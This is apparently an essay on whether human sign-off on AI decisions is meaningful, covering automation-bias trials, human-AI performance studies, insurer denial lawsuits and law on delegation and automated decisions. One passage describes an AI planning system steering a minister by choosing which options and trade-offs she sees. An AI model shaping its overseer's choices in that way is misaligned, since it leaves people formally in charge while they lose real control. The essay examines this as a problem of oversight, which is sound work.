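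Delegation can create problems even when the experts are human. Voters may be unable to tell whether the minister or her experts made a decision. *Delegation and accountability* models politicians who can either make policy themselves or leave it to an expert official, and finds that delegating can give them plausible deniability. In some circumstances, voters do better if the law restricts politicians' ability to delegate. Plausible deniability may therefore give the minister a reason to rely on the system, regardless of how well it plans.

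### Citizens set the aims, experts find the means

Christiano proposes a division of labour in which citizens choose society's aims, and politicians, officials and experts work out how to achieve them. In his view, citizens don't need to master hospital budgets to have an equal say. They remain in charge as long as the others faithfully pursue those aims, much as a taxi passenger chooses the destination without knowing the route.

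Central banks fit this description well where elected politicians set the inflation target. The bank chooses the interest rate, and the public can see whether inflation is close to the target. If the minister could give her AI system an equally clear aim, she might not need to understand how the system pursued it.

Most political aims are vaguer than an inflation target. Suppose parliament wants shorter drives to maternity wards. One plan cuts the average drive from 30 minutes to 25 but leaves some villages two hours away. Another cuts it only to 28 minutes but brings everyone within an hour. Both achieve the aim, so whoever chooses between them is deciding how much villages matter compared with towns. Parliament could settle this by setting a maximum drive time, but a plan for 120 hospitals involves many such choices, and parliament would find it hard to anticipate them all.

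The means can also change what people want, because people often find out how much they value something only when they see what they would have to give up for it. The minister might tell the system that preventing one death from stroke is worth 1,000 hours of extra driving, then reasonably change her mind when she discovers that women in a single valley would do nearly all the driving. A good civil servant who noticed the problem would bring it back to her before writing the rest of the plan. A system that works through thousands of options may settle such conflicts using her original number, and they may not appear in the summary.

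She could ask the system to report every case in which a small change in her priorities would change the plan. She could then make some of the choices herself without understanding the calculations. But there might be hundreds of these cases, and someone would have to pick out the important ones. If the system does that, it also influences which aims she thinks about.

That influence is the hardest problem for the division of labour, because the minister learns what is possible largely from the system. If it offers three plans and all of them close the same ward, she may conclude that nobody can save the ward and stop trying. She will then sincerely want what the system offers, and the system will appear to be carrying out her wishes. Civil servants have always been able to steer ministers in this way, but rival departments, opposition parties and outside experts could point out the options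 they had left out.

Measuring results doesn't fully solve this either, because someone has to decide whether a measure such as average waiting time captures what patients care about. Rost points out that a sufficiently advanced system might understand how measures relate to values better than any of its overseers, who would then need its help to decide how to judge it. The minister isn't in that position yet, since patients can tell her that a hospital with short waiting times treats them badly. She could also ask a second supplier's system for plans that keep the ward open, but if both systems learned from the same hospital records, they may miss the same options.

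## Whether approval without evaluation improves decisions

People often defend human approval as a safeguard because a person can stop a system when it is wrong. Whether approval improves decisions depends on how often that happens and how often the person stops the system when it is right.

### The arithmetic of overruling

Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions and is right with probability p. A reviewer overturns its right answers at rate a and its wrong answers at rate b. Overturning a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question makes it right, so she corrects a share (1 − p) × b of all answers and spoils a share p × a. Her review makes the answers more accurate only if

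(1 − p) × b > p × a.

A reviewer improves on the system's decisions only if more than half of the answers she overturns are wrong. If the system is right 95% of the time, she has to be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. At 99%, she has to be more than 99 times as likely.

A reviewer can tell good answers from bad ones much better than chance and still make decisions worse overall. Suppose she overturns 60% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. The table shows her effect on 10,000 decisions as the system becomes more accurate.

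| System's accuracy | Wrong answers she corrects | Right answers she spoils | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,200 | 400 | 800 more right answers |
| 90% | 600 | 450 | 150 more right answers |
| 95% | 300 | 475 | 175 fewer right answers |
| 99% | 60 | 495 | 435 fewer right answers |

Her judgment is equally good in every row, but she does more harm than good once the system is right more than about 92% of the time. If the system is right 99% of the time and she still catches 60% of its errors, she improves the decisions only if she overturns less than about 0.6% of its right answers.

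The health minister can't tell good plans from bad ones, so she would overturn both at the same rate. If she overturned 10% of the answers of a system that is right 95% of the time, accuracy would fall to 86%. If she signed everything, it would stay at 95%, and her approval would do neither harm nor good. The 86% figure assumes yes-or-no questions, where overturning a wrong answer gives the right one. With hospital plans she would do a little worse, because she could reject a bad plan and still not have a good one.

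In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a hypothetical diagnostic system that is right in 90% of cases and doctors who are right in 80%, and considers how often the doctors could tell the system's right answers from its wrong ones. If a doctor makes an independent yes-or-no diagnosis and always chooses it over the system's, she corrects 80% of the system's errors but rejects 20% of its right answers. She is therefore four times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. To improve on the system's accuracy, she would need to be more than nine times as likely, because its right answers outnumber its wrong ones nine to one. She could still help by overruling the system only when she is unusually sure, provided that she is right more often when she feels sure.

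Review can do more good than harm even if it adds more errors than it removes, provided it catches enough of the rare, grave ones. A system that is right 99% of the time makes 100 errors in 10,000 decisions. Suppose five of them would each do as much harm as 1,000 ordinary mistakes. If the reviewer in the table catches three of those five, she prevents the equivalent of more than 3,000 ordinary mistakes and causes 495. If she misses all five, which could easily happen because grave errors aren't always obvious, her review still does more harm than good. Review also does less harm if the answers she overturns are only sent to someone else for a second look.

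### Automation bias

So far a and b have been fixed numbers, but a system's advice can affect how well people judge. Automation bias, first described in aviation, is the tendency to accept automated advice and neglect evidence against it. It lowers b, the rate at which reviewers catch errors.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested how people cope when a system breaks down. They asked 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students, to each classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. Participants read that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers had edited its advice so that it was right in nine of the first ten cases, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last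 ten, they also paired each sound with the image of a different recording as an extra sign that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block they did worse than the system, which made only one mistake. They must have rejected between about 10% and 21% of its right answers, depending on how often they corrected that mistake. In the other three blocks they did better than the system, but not as well as participants did before they saw its advice. The system was always wrong in the last block, so anyone who realised this could have got full marks by contradicting it every time. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and 18 said so when the researchers asked about changes.

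Half of the participants had to answer before seeing the system's advice, a technique called cognitive forcing that is meant to keep people thinking for themselves. In the last block, this group scored 52%, compared with 65% for the group that saw the advice first. Participants who had to answer first also became less confident in their initial answers during the experiment, although those answers got no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves rather than the system.

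These participants might still be useful as a safeguard in case the system breaks down. Their involvement lowered accuracy by about 9 points when the system was right 90% of the time and raised it by 58 points when the system was always wrong. If a system were always in one of these two states, they would raise its overall accuracy only if it was broken more than about 13% of the time. A hospital would probably notice such frequent failures in other ways. But this was a laboratory test of one skill, and the system failed much faster and more completely than most real ones do. Subtler failures would be harder to spot, although doctors would normally know more about the patient.

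Experience helps people catch a system's errors, but perhaps not enough for their review to improve its decisions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was correct, inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly, and very experienced readers 82%. When it was wrong, these figures fell to 20% and 46%. The very experienced readers therefore replaced 18% of correct suggestions with wrong ratings and corrected 46% of wrong suggestions. At those rates, they would be more accurate than a system alone only if it was right less than about 72% of the time. For the inexperienced readers, the limit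 would be about 49%.

Training in AI doesn't seem to prevent the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning and the others scored 85%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. This probably overstates automation bias, because the comparison group had good advice on all six cases. Some of the gap would have appeared even if the first group had received no recommendations on the three cases with errors.

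Most of these tasks had answers that an expert could check. The minister's decision is harder to check, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a system more as its output becomes harder to verify.

### When people and AI do better together

Experiments with planted errors may give too bleak a picture, because their designers chose the errors to find out whether people would miss them. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides broader evidence by combining the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, each of which measured how well people did alone, AI did alone and the two did together. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

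On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 standard deviations. When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same design for several tasks. An AI system spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people with 55%, and the two together with 69%, so adding people made the results less accurate than the system's alone. The AI was also 73% accurate at identifying birds in photographs, but people were 81% accurate, and the two together reached 90%. To reach 90%, the people must have corrected at least 63% of the system's errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect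 that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

This is bad news for human review, because more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews as AI improves. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Today's models are much stronger, but Fuqua (2026), in *Human Review as the AI Bottleneck*, describes a Yale trial with more than 500 professionals in which stronger models produced better work, but the improvement disappeared after a person reviewed it. Reviewers often edited the best work back towards the average.

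However, most of the experiments behind these averages gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had used. A typical experiment lasted one session, with about 30 cases and no practice, and never told participants whether they had been right. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback. When people got explanations from the AI but no feedback, they did 0.31 standard deviations worse with the AI than the better of the person or the AI alone. When they got both, they did about 0.30 better, though the true effect could be zero. No experiment had varied the feedback itself, so something else about those studies may explain the difference.

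If improvement depends on feedback, reviewers could get better at jobs where they soon find out whether they were right, such as predicting how many beds a hospital will need next week. The minister would learn much less from her one plan a year, because people learn poorly from late or unreliable feedback, as Berger and colleagues note.

People may also make less effort when a system is good. In one economic model of delegation, a better agent gave the principal less reason to gather information herself. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports a similar effect in an online fact-checking experiment, where people made less effort when the AI was confident. They also gave its predictions too little weight, mostly because they were too confident in their own judgment. A reviewer can therefore put little effort into a case and still overrule the system.

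In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua observed professional recruiters who worked with AI of different quality. Those with the worse AI, mainly the more experienced ones, learned to work with it better and improved their performance. Dell'Acqua concludes that the best joint results may require a lower-quality AI. That could make sense if a person must stay involved for other reasons. If accuracy is the only aim, using the better system without asking people to second-guess it would usually be simpler.

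### Policies that assume review works

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. Others stress that officials are free to depart from a machine's advice, and seven of the 41 call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green found that few of these policies cite any evidence that people can perform the roles assigned to them.

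An agency can satisfy a ban on fully automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Giving that person real discretion can also lead to bad decisions. London police using live facial recognition thought its matches were correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges, by contrast, often overrule software that recommends releasing a defendant before trial, and Green thinks this mostly makes decisions worse. In several places, judges have jailed more people than the software advised, and they have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

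It is harder to say that the judges were wrong than that the police were, because a facial recognition match is either the right person or not, whereas a judge may have given a risk of reoffending more weight than the software's designers did. The racial disparity is difficult to defend whatever weight a judge gives that risk.

Under policies that call for meaningful involvement, reviewers are usually supposed to understand the system. But Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust a system more even when it was wrong, and one in which a more transparent model made them worse at noticing its mistakes. According to some official guidance, decisions should count as fully automated if reviewers agree with the system too often. Following that guidance could easily make decisions worse. If a system is right 99% of the time and reviewers overturn 5% of its answers to show their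 independence, at least four out of five of those reversals will be mistakes.

Green worries that a promise of human review makes people comfortable with algorithms that an agency shouldn't use at all, and shifts blame to junior staff. He doesn't conclude that governments should let algorithms decide alone. He would require an agency to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that its reviewers can do their job, and to get public approval before using it. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) uses that term for a promise of human review when nobody has shown that the reviewer makes a difference. It compares the practice to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are.

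### Denials at health insurers

Two American lawsuits concern reviewers who allegedly had little chance to disagree. In the first, patients' families are suing UnitedHealth over nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how many days of care a patient should need by comparing them with about six million others. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, describes the lead case in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. Gene Lokken, who was 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

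Internal documents show that UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. A reviewer in that position might spot every mistake and still correct hardly any, because the target discourages overriding the algorithm whether its projection is right or wrong.

According to the complaint, about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials, and about 90% of the appealed denials were reversed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nobody would know how many of the other 99,800 were wrong. Many people have called the 90% the algorithm's error rate, but it covers only appealed denials, and patients with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal. Still, such a high reversal rate should have prompted the company to check a random sample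 of the denials that patients didn't appeal.

UnitedHealth has said that nH Predict is a guide to the care a patient may need, that it doesn't make coverage decisions, and that the suit has no merit. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota allowed the suit to proceed on the claim that the company broke its contracts with patients. In March 2026, another judge in the case ordered the company to hand over information about how nH Predict was built and whether it was meant to replace doctors. The court has not yet decided whether the families can sue on behalf of everyone affected.

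The other case is closer to pure approval without evaluation. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) shows, from internal documents and interviews with former executives, that doctors at the insurer Cigna rejected claims without opening patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former company doctor said. According to the complaint that followed, a system called PxDx let doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second.

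Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It says PxDx is simple sorting software rather than AI, and doesn't deny anyone care because it deals with payment for treatment patients have already had. Even if all of that is true, a doctor who spends a second on a claim can't catch the software's mistakes, so the doctor's approval doesn't make the decision more accurate. On 30 October 2026, the plaintiffs asked a federal court in California to let them sue on behalf of three million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

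### Reviews that caught errors

Appeals are also a form of human review, and they seem to catch many mistakes. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that in 2023, insurers in Medicare Advantage, the private version of US public insurance for older people, refused 3.2 million requests to approve care in advance. Patients appealed about 12% of these refusals and won more than 80% of the appeals, or over 300,000. Whoever decides an appeal has advantages the original reviewer lacked, because somebody has objected to the decision and may have sent new evidence, but most people never appeal.

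Green mentions a case in which ordinary reviewers did well. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software estimates how likely a child is to be taken from home within two years, and child welfare workers use the estimate to help decide which families to investigate. One evaluation found that staff overrode many of the software's errors. They presumably had information about the families besides the score. A reviewer who knows something the system doesn't can be useful even if the system is better on average.

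Doctors may also be less suggestible at work than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which researchers tried to tell from doctors' notes whether the doctors had used the chatbot, and did hardly better than chance. The researchers take this as strong evidence that the doctors weren't simply adopting the chatbot's assessments, but the notes would also look alike if the chatbot usually reached the same conclusions as the doctors. The result also doesn't show whether the doctors would have caught a serious mistake. In lending, a field experiment described in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) also suggests that complete trust in AI isn't the best strategy.

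Some design changes help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial much like the one in Pakistan. In it, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained a serious planted error in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light showing the average accuracy rating that three models from other companies or model families gave its advice. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher. This is encouraging, but the other models did much of the evaluating, and the traffic light would stay green for any mistake that all the models shared.

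Organisations can also give people only the parts of a job that they do better than the system. Vaccaro and colleagues think this might have improved many of the decisions they studied, but only three of their 106 experiments divided the work in advance, too few to tell whether it helps. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers should watch for changes across thousands of cases, because a doctor who sees one patient at a time may not notice that a system has started to fail.

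Any design should be tested. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) proposes that companies plant known errors in reviewers' work and measure how many the reviewers catch. The catch rate would estimate b. Companies would also have to count how many correct answers the same reviewers reject, because someone who rejects everything will catch every planted error. They should repeat the test after people have used the system for a while. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports that people who got direct answers from an AI system relied on it more over time, and then missed even obvious errors.

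### What this means for the four positions

This evidence supports the competence view most. When a system has a good record on questions that people can grade, and reviewers can't beat it, routinely letting them overrule it leads to more wrong diagnoses and more wrongly jailed defendants. Supporters of the view could still favor keeping a reviewer to guard against grave errors or a sudden breakdown, if tests showed that she would notice them. But all the calculations depend on p, which nobody knows for the hospital plan's trade-offs.

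Many people hope that a reviewer who understands a system will catch its mistakes, but so far explanations alone haven't reliably had that effect, which is a problem for the understanding view. Danaher and Lazar can reply that governments owe people explanations out of respect, and so that people can hold officials to account, whether or not reviewers become more accurate. The insurance appeals also support the demand that people be able to contest decisions about themselves, since a patient who knows why an insurer refused to pay can point out what it got wrong.

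This doesn't refute the authorisation view, which doesn't depend on the minister's signature making the plan better. But it means she can't honestly tell patients that her signature protected them from the system's mistakes. It also suggests how she should use her veto. If she rejects a plan on a hunch that its stroke forecasts are wrong, she will probably make things worse. The system's accuracy doesn't matter, though, when she rejects a plan because it closes a ward she promised to keep open, since voters chose her, not the system, to make such promises.

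Supporters of the delegation view need to examine more closely what monitoring involves. A person who approves each decision may learn very little about the system, as the heart-sound trial showed. Planted errors, random audits and comparisons with other systems would tell the minister more, and she could respond by replacing the system rather than correcting it case by case. But an auditor can only plant an error that somebody already knows is an error. The minister's auditors could double a bed forecast and see whether her staff noticed. They couldn't plant an error in the balance between maternity care and stroke care, because they don't know which balance would be wrong.

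## What the law requires of the person who signs

The minister's signature puts the hospital plan into effect even if it doesn't improve the plan. A patient could ask a court to overturn the plan by arguing that the approval was invalid because the minister couldn't judge what she was approving. Judges have heard similar arguments for centuries, though usually about people who hadn't read a document rather than documents nobody could understand. They have sometimes required the approver to look into the decision first, but more often they have asked only whether she had the authority to make it.

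### Signing and deciding

A person can sign a document without touching it. The US Constitution provides that if the president approves a bill, "he shall sign it", and the Justice Department's *Whether the President May Sign a Bill* (2005) concluded that using an autopen, a machine that copies signatures, meets this requirement. It relied partly on English cases. In 1632, a court apparently accepted that the officers of a royal forest could bind themselves with a single seal if they all agreed to it. In 1701, Chief Justice Holt held that a man who authorised someone else to write his name on a bill of exchange, a written order to pay money, had in law written it himself.

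The lawyers stressed that the president may not delegate the decision to approve a bill. Anyone can write the signature, because it only records his decision. This requirement leaves open how much he has to know about the bill.

A British case depended on the same distinction. In 1973, the government interned Gerry Adams, later the leader of the Irish republican party Sinn Féin, without trial. The legislation allowed junior ministers to sign internment orders, but only the Secretary of State could decide to make them. A junior minister signed Adams's order, and the Secretary of State never considered his case. In 2020, the UK Supreme Court held that the order was therefore invalid and quashed Adams's convictions for trying to escape. Parliament later legislated to reverse the ruling's effects.

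The dispute over President Biden's autopen began with how documents were signed and turned to whether he had made the decisions himself. TRT World's *Trump declares Biden's autopen-signed pardons 'void'* reports that in March 2025 President Trump declared Biden's pardons for members of Congress who had investigated the attack on the Capitol void because an autopen had signed them. Trump added that Biden "did not know anything about them", and conceded that a court would have to decide. The complaint about the signature is weak. In TRT World's *Can Trump overturn Biden's pardons if they were signed by autopen?*, the law professor David Levine points out that nobody doubts American banknotes because the treasurer didn't sign each one by hand. Barack Obama used an autopen in 2011 to sign an extension of the Patriot Act while he was abroad.

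The second complaint would matter if it were true. Biden said in July 2025 that he had made every decision himself. But the *New York Times* reported that when he granted clemency to large groups of prisoners, he approved the criteria rather than each name, and his staff produced the final lists. In October 2025, Republicans on a House of Representatives committee accused his aides of hiding his mental decline and acting without his approval. DCNews' *Donald Trump l-a făcut de râs pe Joe Biden* reports that Trump then cancelled everything Biden had signed by autopen, which Trump estimated at about 92% of Biden's documents.

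This has had little practical effect on the pardons. The Huckabee Post's *Stunning judicial news* cites a March 2026 CBS News report that prosecutors had dropped a criminal investigation because they couldn't find a "legal hook". But a senior official told Rabinowitz and Reid (2026), in *Justice Department autopen investigation isn’t over yet, official says*, that prosecutors were still looking into whether aides had exceeded what Biden authorised, though the official didn't think "smart people in the room" doubted a president's right to use an autopen for pardons. By September, nobody had been charged and the department had shelved the matter, according to The Western Journal's *Trump Gets China's Xi Jinping to Belly Laugh* (2026). *Trump Just Said What He Will Do About Biden's Autopen Pardon* (Charles, 2026) reports that Trump still doubts the pardon of the former health official Anthony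 Fauci but doesn't plan to challenge it. In *How Bulletproof Are Joe Biden’s Pardons?*, the columnist John Green (2026), who wants prosecutors to test the pardons, complains that Trump's declaration changed nothing because no court has ruled on it.

Even Biden's critics mostly argue that he didn't know about the pardons or lacked the capacity to approve them, not that he failed to weigh each one on its merits. The standard for capacity is low. To make a valid contract, for example, people generally need to be able to understand what sort of thing they are signing, but not whether it is a good deal. The minister easily meets this standard, and she also has the minimal intention that Raz requires of legislators.

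The hospital plan is more like Biden's criteria than his signature. A president who decides to release prisoners who meet certain criteria has made a real decision, and somebody can check each name against it. If his staff included a prisoner who didn't meet the criteria, it would be hard to call that release the president's decision. The minister could have had the same problem if she had approved only the plan's aims and left the system to fill in the details, but she avoided it by signing the final text.

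### Deciding through other people

British ministers don't have to personally make most of the decisions the law gives them. During the Second World War, a senior official requisitioned the food company Carltona's factory, using a power that in practice belonged to the minister of works. The company objected that the minister had never considered the matter. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), Lord Greene held that ministers have far too many functions to attend to them all personally, so an official's decision counts as the minister's own.

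He also said this was acceptable because the minister must answer to Parliament for what officials do, and for choosing someone too junior to handle an important matter competently. This is close to the delegation view, except that Parliament rather than a court judges whether the minister delegated well.

Parliament has since extended the idea to machines. Under the Social Security Act 1998, a computer may make benefit decisions on the minister's behalf if an official is responsible for its operation. Nobody has to approve each decision, because the authority comes from the statute.

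Without such a statute, a computer's output may have no legal effect. An Australian tax officer entered some details into a system that generated a letter telling a taxpayer named Pintarich that he could settle his debt, including interest, for a lump sum. The officer didn't check the letter. When the tax office later demanded more interest, Pintarich argued that it had already decided to waive it. In 2018, two of the three judges on his appeal disagreed, because nobody had gone through the mental process of making that decision. The third thought that the legal idea of a decision had to adapt to automation. On the majority's view, a plan that went straight from the AI system to the hospitals might not be a decision, but the minister did decide to sign her plan.

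Judges do ask what a minister knew when the minister made a decision personally. In *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend* (1986), an Australian minister had approved a grant of land to Aboriginal owners. The papers he relied on left out a mining company's correction to an earlier report's description of where a large uranium deposit was. The High Court set the decision aside. Chief Justice Gibbs accepted that a minister can't read everything and may rely on a summary. But if the summary leaves out an important fact that the minister is legally bound to consider, the minister hasn't considered it.

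A patient challenging a minister's approval of hospital closures has her best chance if the minister failed to consider something the law required. Suppose the hospital statute requires the minister to consider travel times, and the minister relied on an AI system's summary that didn't mention that one closure would leave a valley two hours from the nearest maternity ward. A court could strike down the approval without deciding whether the closure was wise. The patient would still have to find the omission, but a missing fact is easier to find than a bad estimate among thousands.

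### The one who decides must hear

In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the US Supreme Court considered an order by the Secretary of Agriculture that limited what agents at the Kansas City stockyards could charge for selling animals. The law required him to give them a full hearing first, but the agents complained that he had signed the order without hearing or reading any of the evidence or their arguments. The Court held that the order was invalid if this was true. "The one who decides must hear," wrote Chief Justice Hughes. Subordinates could collect and sift the evidence, but the Secretary had to consider and appraise it himself.

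The case came back two years later, after the Secretary had explained what he did. The transcript ran to more than 10,000 pages. He had dipped into it, read the agents' written arguments and talked to his staff. The Court didn't decide whether this was enough. It struck down the order because the agents had never had a fair chance to answer the government's case against them.

By 1941 the Secretary had issued a new order, and the agents' lawyers had questioned him at length about how he had studied the evidence. This time the Court upheld it. Justice Frankfurter wrote that the questioning should never have happened, since nobody may question a judge about how he reached a verdict. Later courts have allowed such questioning mainly where there is strong evidence of bad faith.

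The rulings are consistent, but they create a duty that is very hard to enforce. An official has to appraise the evidence, and judges will generally assume that she did. This assumption is reasonable because if every loser could cross-examine the official, no decision would ever be final, and officials would learn to give rehearsed answers. Computer logs may weaken this protection, though. If a log shows that a reviewer had a file open for one second, nobody needs to question her to know that she didn't read it.

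### Buying a company in two hours

The best-known case about approving something too quickly concerns the sale of the railcar company Trans Union. In September 1980, Jerome Van Gorkom, who ran the company, arranged to sell it to the investor Jay Pritzker for $55 a share, when the shares were trading at about $38. The directors met on a Saturday, listened to Van Gorkom for 20 minutes and approved the merger after two hours, without a study of what the company was worth. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening at a party for the opening of Chicago's opera season. Neither he nor any other director had read it.

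In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court ruled 3–2 that the directors had been grossly negligent. American judges normally leave even bad business decisions alone, but only if the directors informed themselves first. The high price was no defence, because the directors had no good way of knowing whether it was high enough. The dissenting judges thought such experienced businesspeople could recognise a good offer when they saw one.

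The merger went ahead, and the shareholders sued for damages. A court can therefore treat an approval as effective and still make the approvers pay for giving it carelessly. The case settled for $23.5 million. Delaware then let companies exempt their directors from paying damages for carelessness, and many did, so the ruling now influences how boards prepare for meetings more than it puts directors' own money at risk.

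Delaware law lets directors rely on experts if they do so in good faith, choose the experts with reasonable care and keep to matters within the experts' competence. Van Gorkom's presentation didn't qualify because he knew little about the basis for the price and hadn't read the agreement. A board that approved an AI-written merger today would probably hire bankers to vouch for it. If the bankers merely repeated the system's valuation, the directors would still be relying on people who knew little about the basis for the price, although the paperwork would look much better than Van Gorkom's.

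### Rules for automated decisions

Unlike these judges, European lawmakers have had to consider decisions that a machine has in effect already made. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based "solely on automated processing" if these have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let people ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

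According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, regulators don't let companies get around the word "solely" with a token reviewer. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the system and enough knowledge to weigh all the relevant data.

The EU's highest court, the CJEU, closed another gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A woman had been refused a loan after the lender received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay. She asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at her score. It described its method in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret, and added that its clients made the lending decisions. The German court that referred the case saw that if that was right, SCHUFA would owe her no explanation because it hadn't made the decision, and the lender couldn't give her one because it didn't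 know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The CJEU held that SCHUFA made an automated decision by producing the score if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains. It also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. The crucial fact, quoted in Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, was that a poor score led "in almost all cases" to a refusal. The judges thus found that SCHUFA had the real authority, although the lender had formal authority. It remains unclear how often a lender has to depart from the scores before the decision counts as its own.

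In 2025, the same court considered a customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had actually used her data, not just a formula. It suggested that telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough. Pamuk criticises this kind of explanation, known as a counterfactual explanation, because people have to take it on trust.

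The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The EU's member states seem to have been wary too. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early text from the member states that appeared to drop the change. A later text restated people's right not to be subject to automated processing, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. The member states agreed their position in October 2026, but negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament has one, as The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* notes. The present Article 22 applies until the negotiations finish.

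Britain has gone further in relaxing its version. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. But the Act permits most significant automated decisions, as long as people are told about them and can comment, get a human to intervene and contest the result. A British company therefore has less reason than a German one to pretend that a person decided. Stricter rules remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

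Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, though the experiments on reviewers suggest that this is hard to do. For some uses of facial recognition, two people must separately confirm a match. Under Article 26, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

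These rules were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. It also weakened a general duty to train staff, so that employers must support their staff's understanding of AI but needn't guarantee a particular level.

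McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that nobody has said who the overseer should be or how regulators will enforce the oversight requirement. The complaint about enforcement is a little unfair, because the Act provides for fines, but the complaint about who the overseer should be is reasonable. McClune describes companies that laid off experienced staff and then rehired them as contractors to supervise the software that had replaced them. This does provide competent overseers, but only until those workers retire.

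| Rule | What the person must know | Time | Power to depart from the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Morgan* (1936) | Must consider and appraise the evidence | No minimum | Complete, since the decision is the official's |
| *Van Gorkom* (1985) | Must gather the information reasonably available | Two hours was too little without preparation | Complete, since the board can refuse |
| GDPR Article 22, as regulators read it | Enough to weigh all the relevant data | No minimum | Must have authority to overrule the system |
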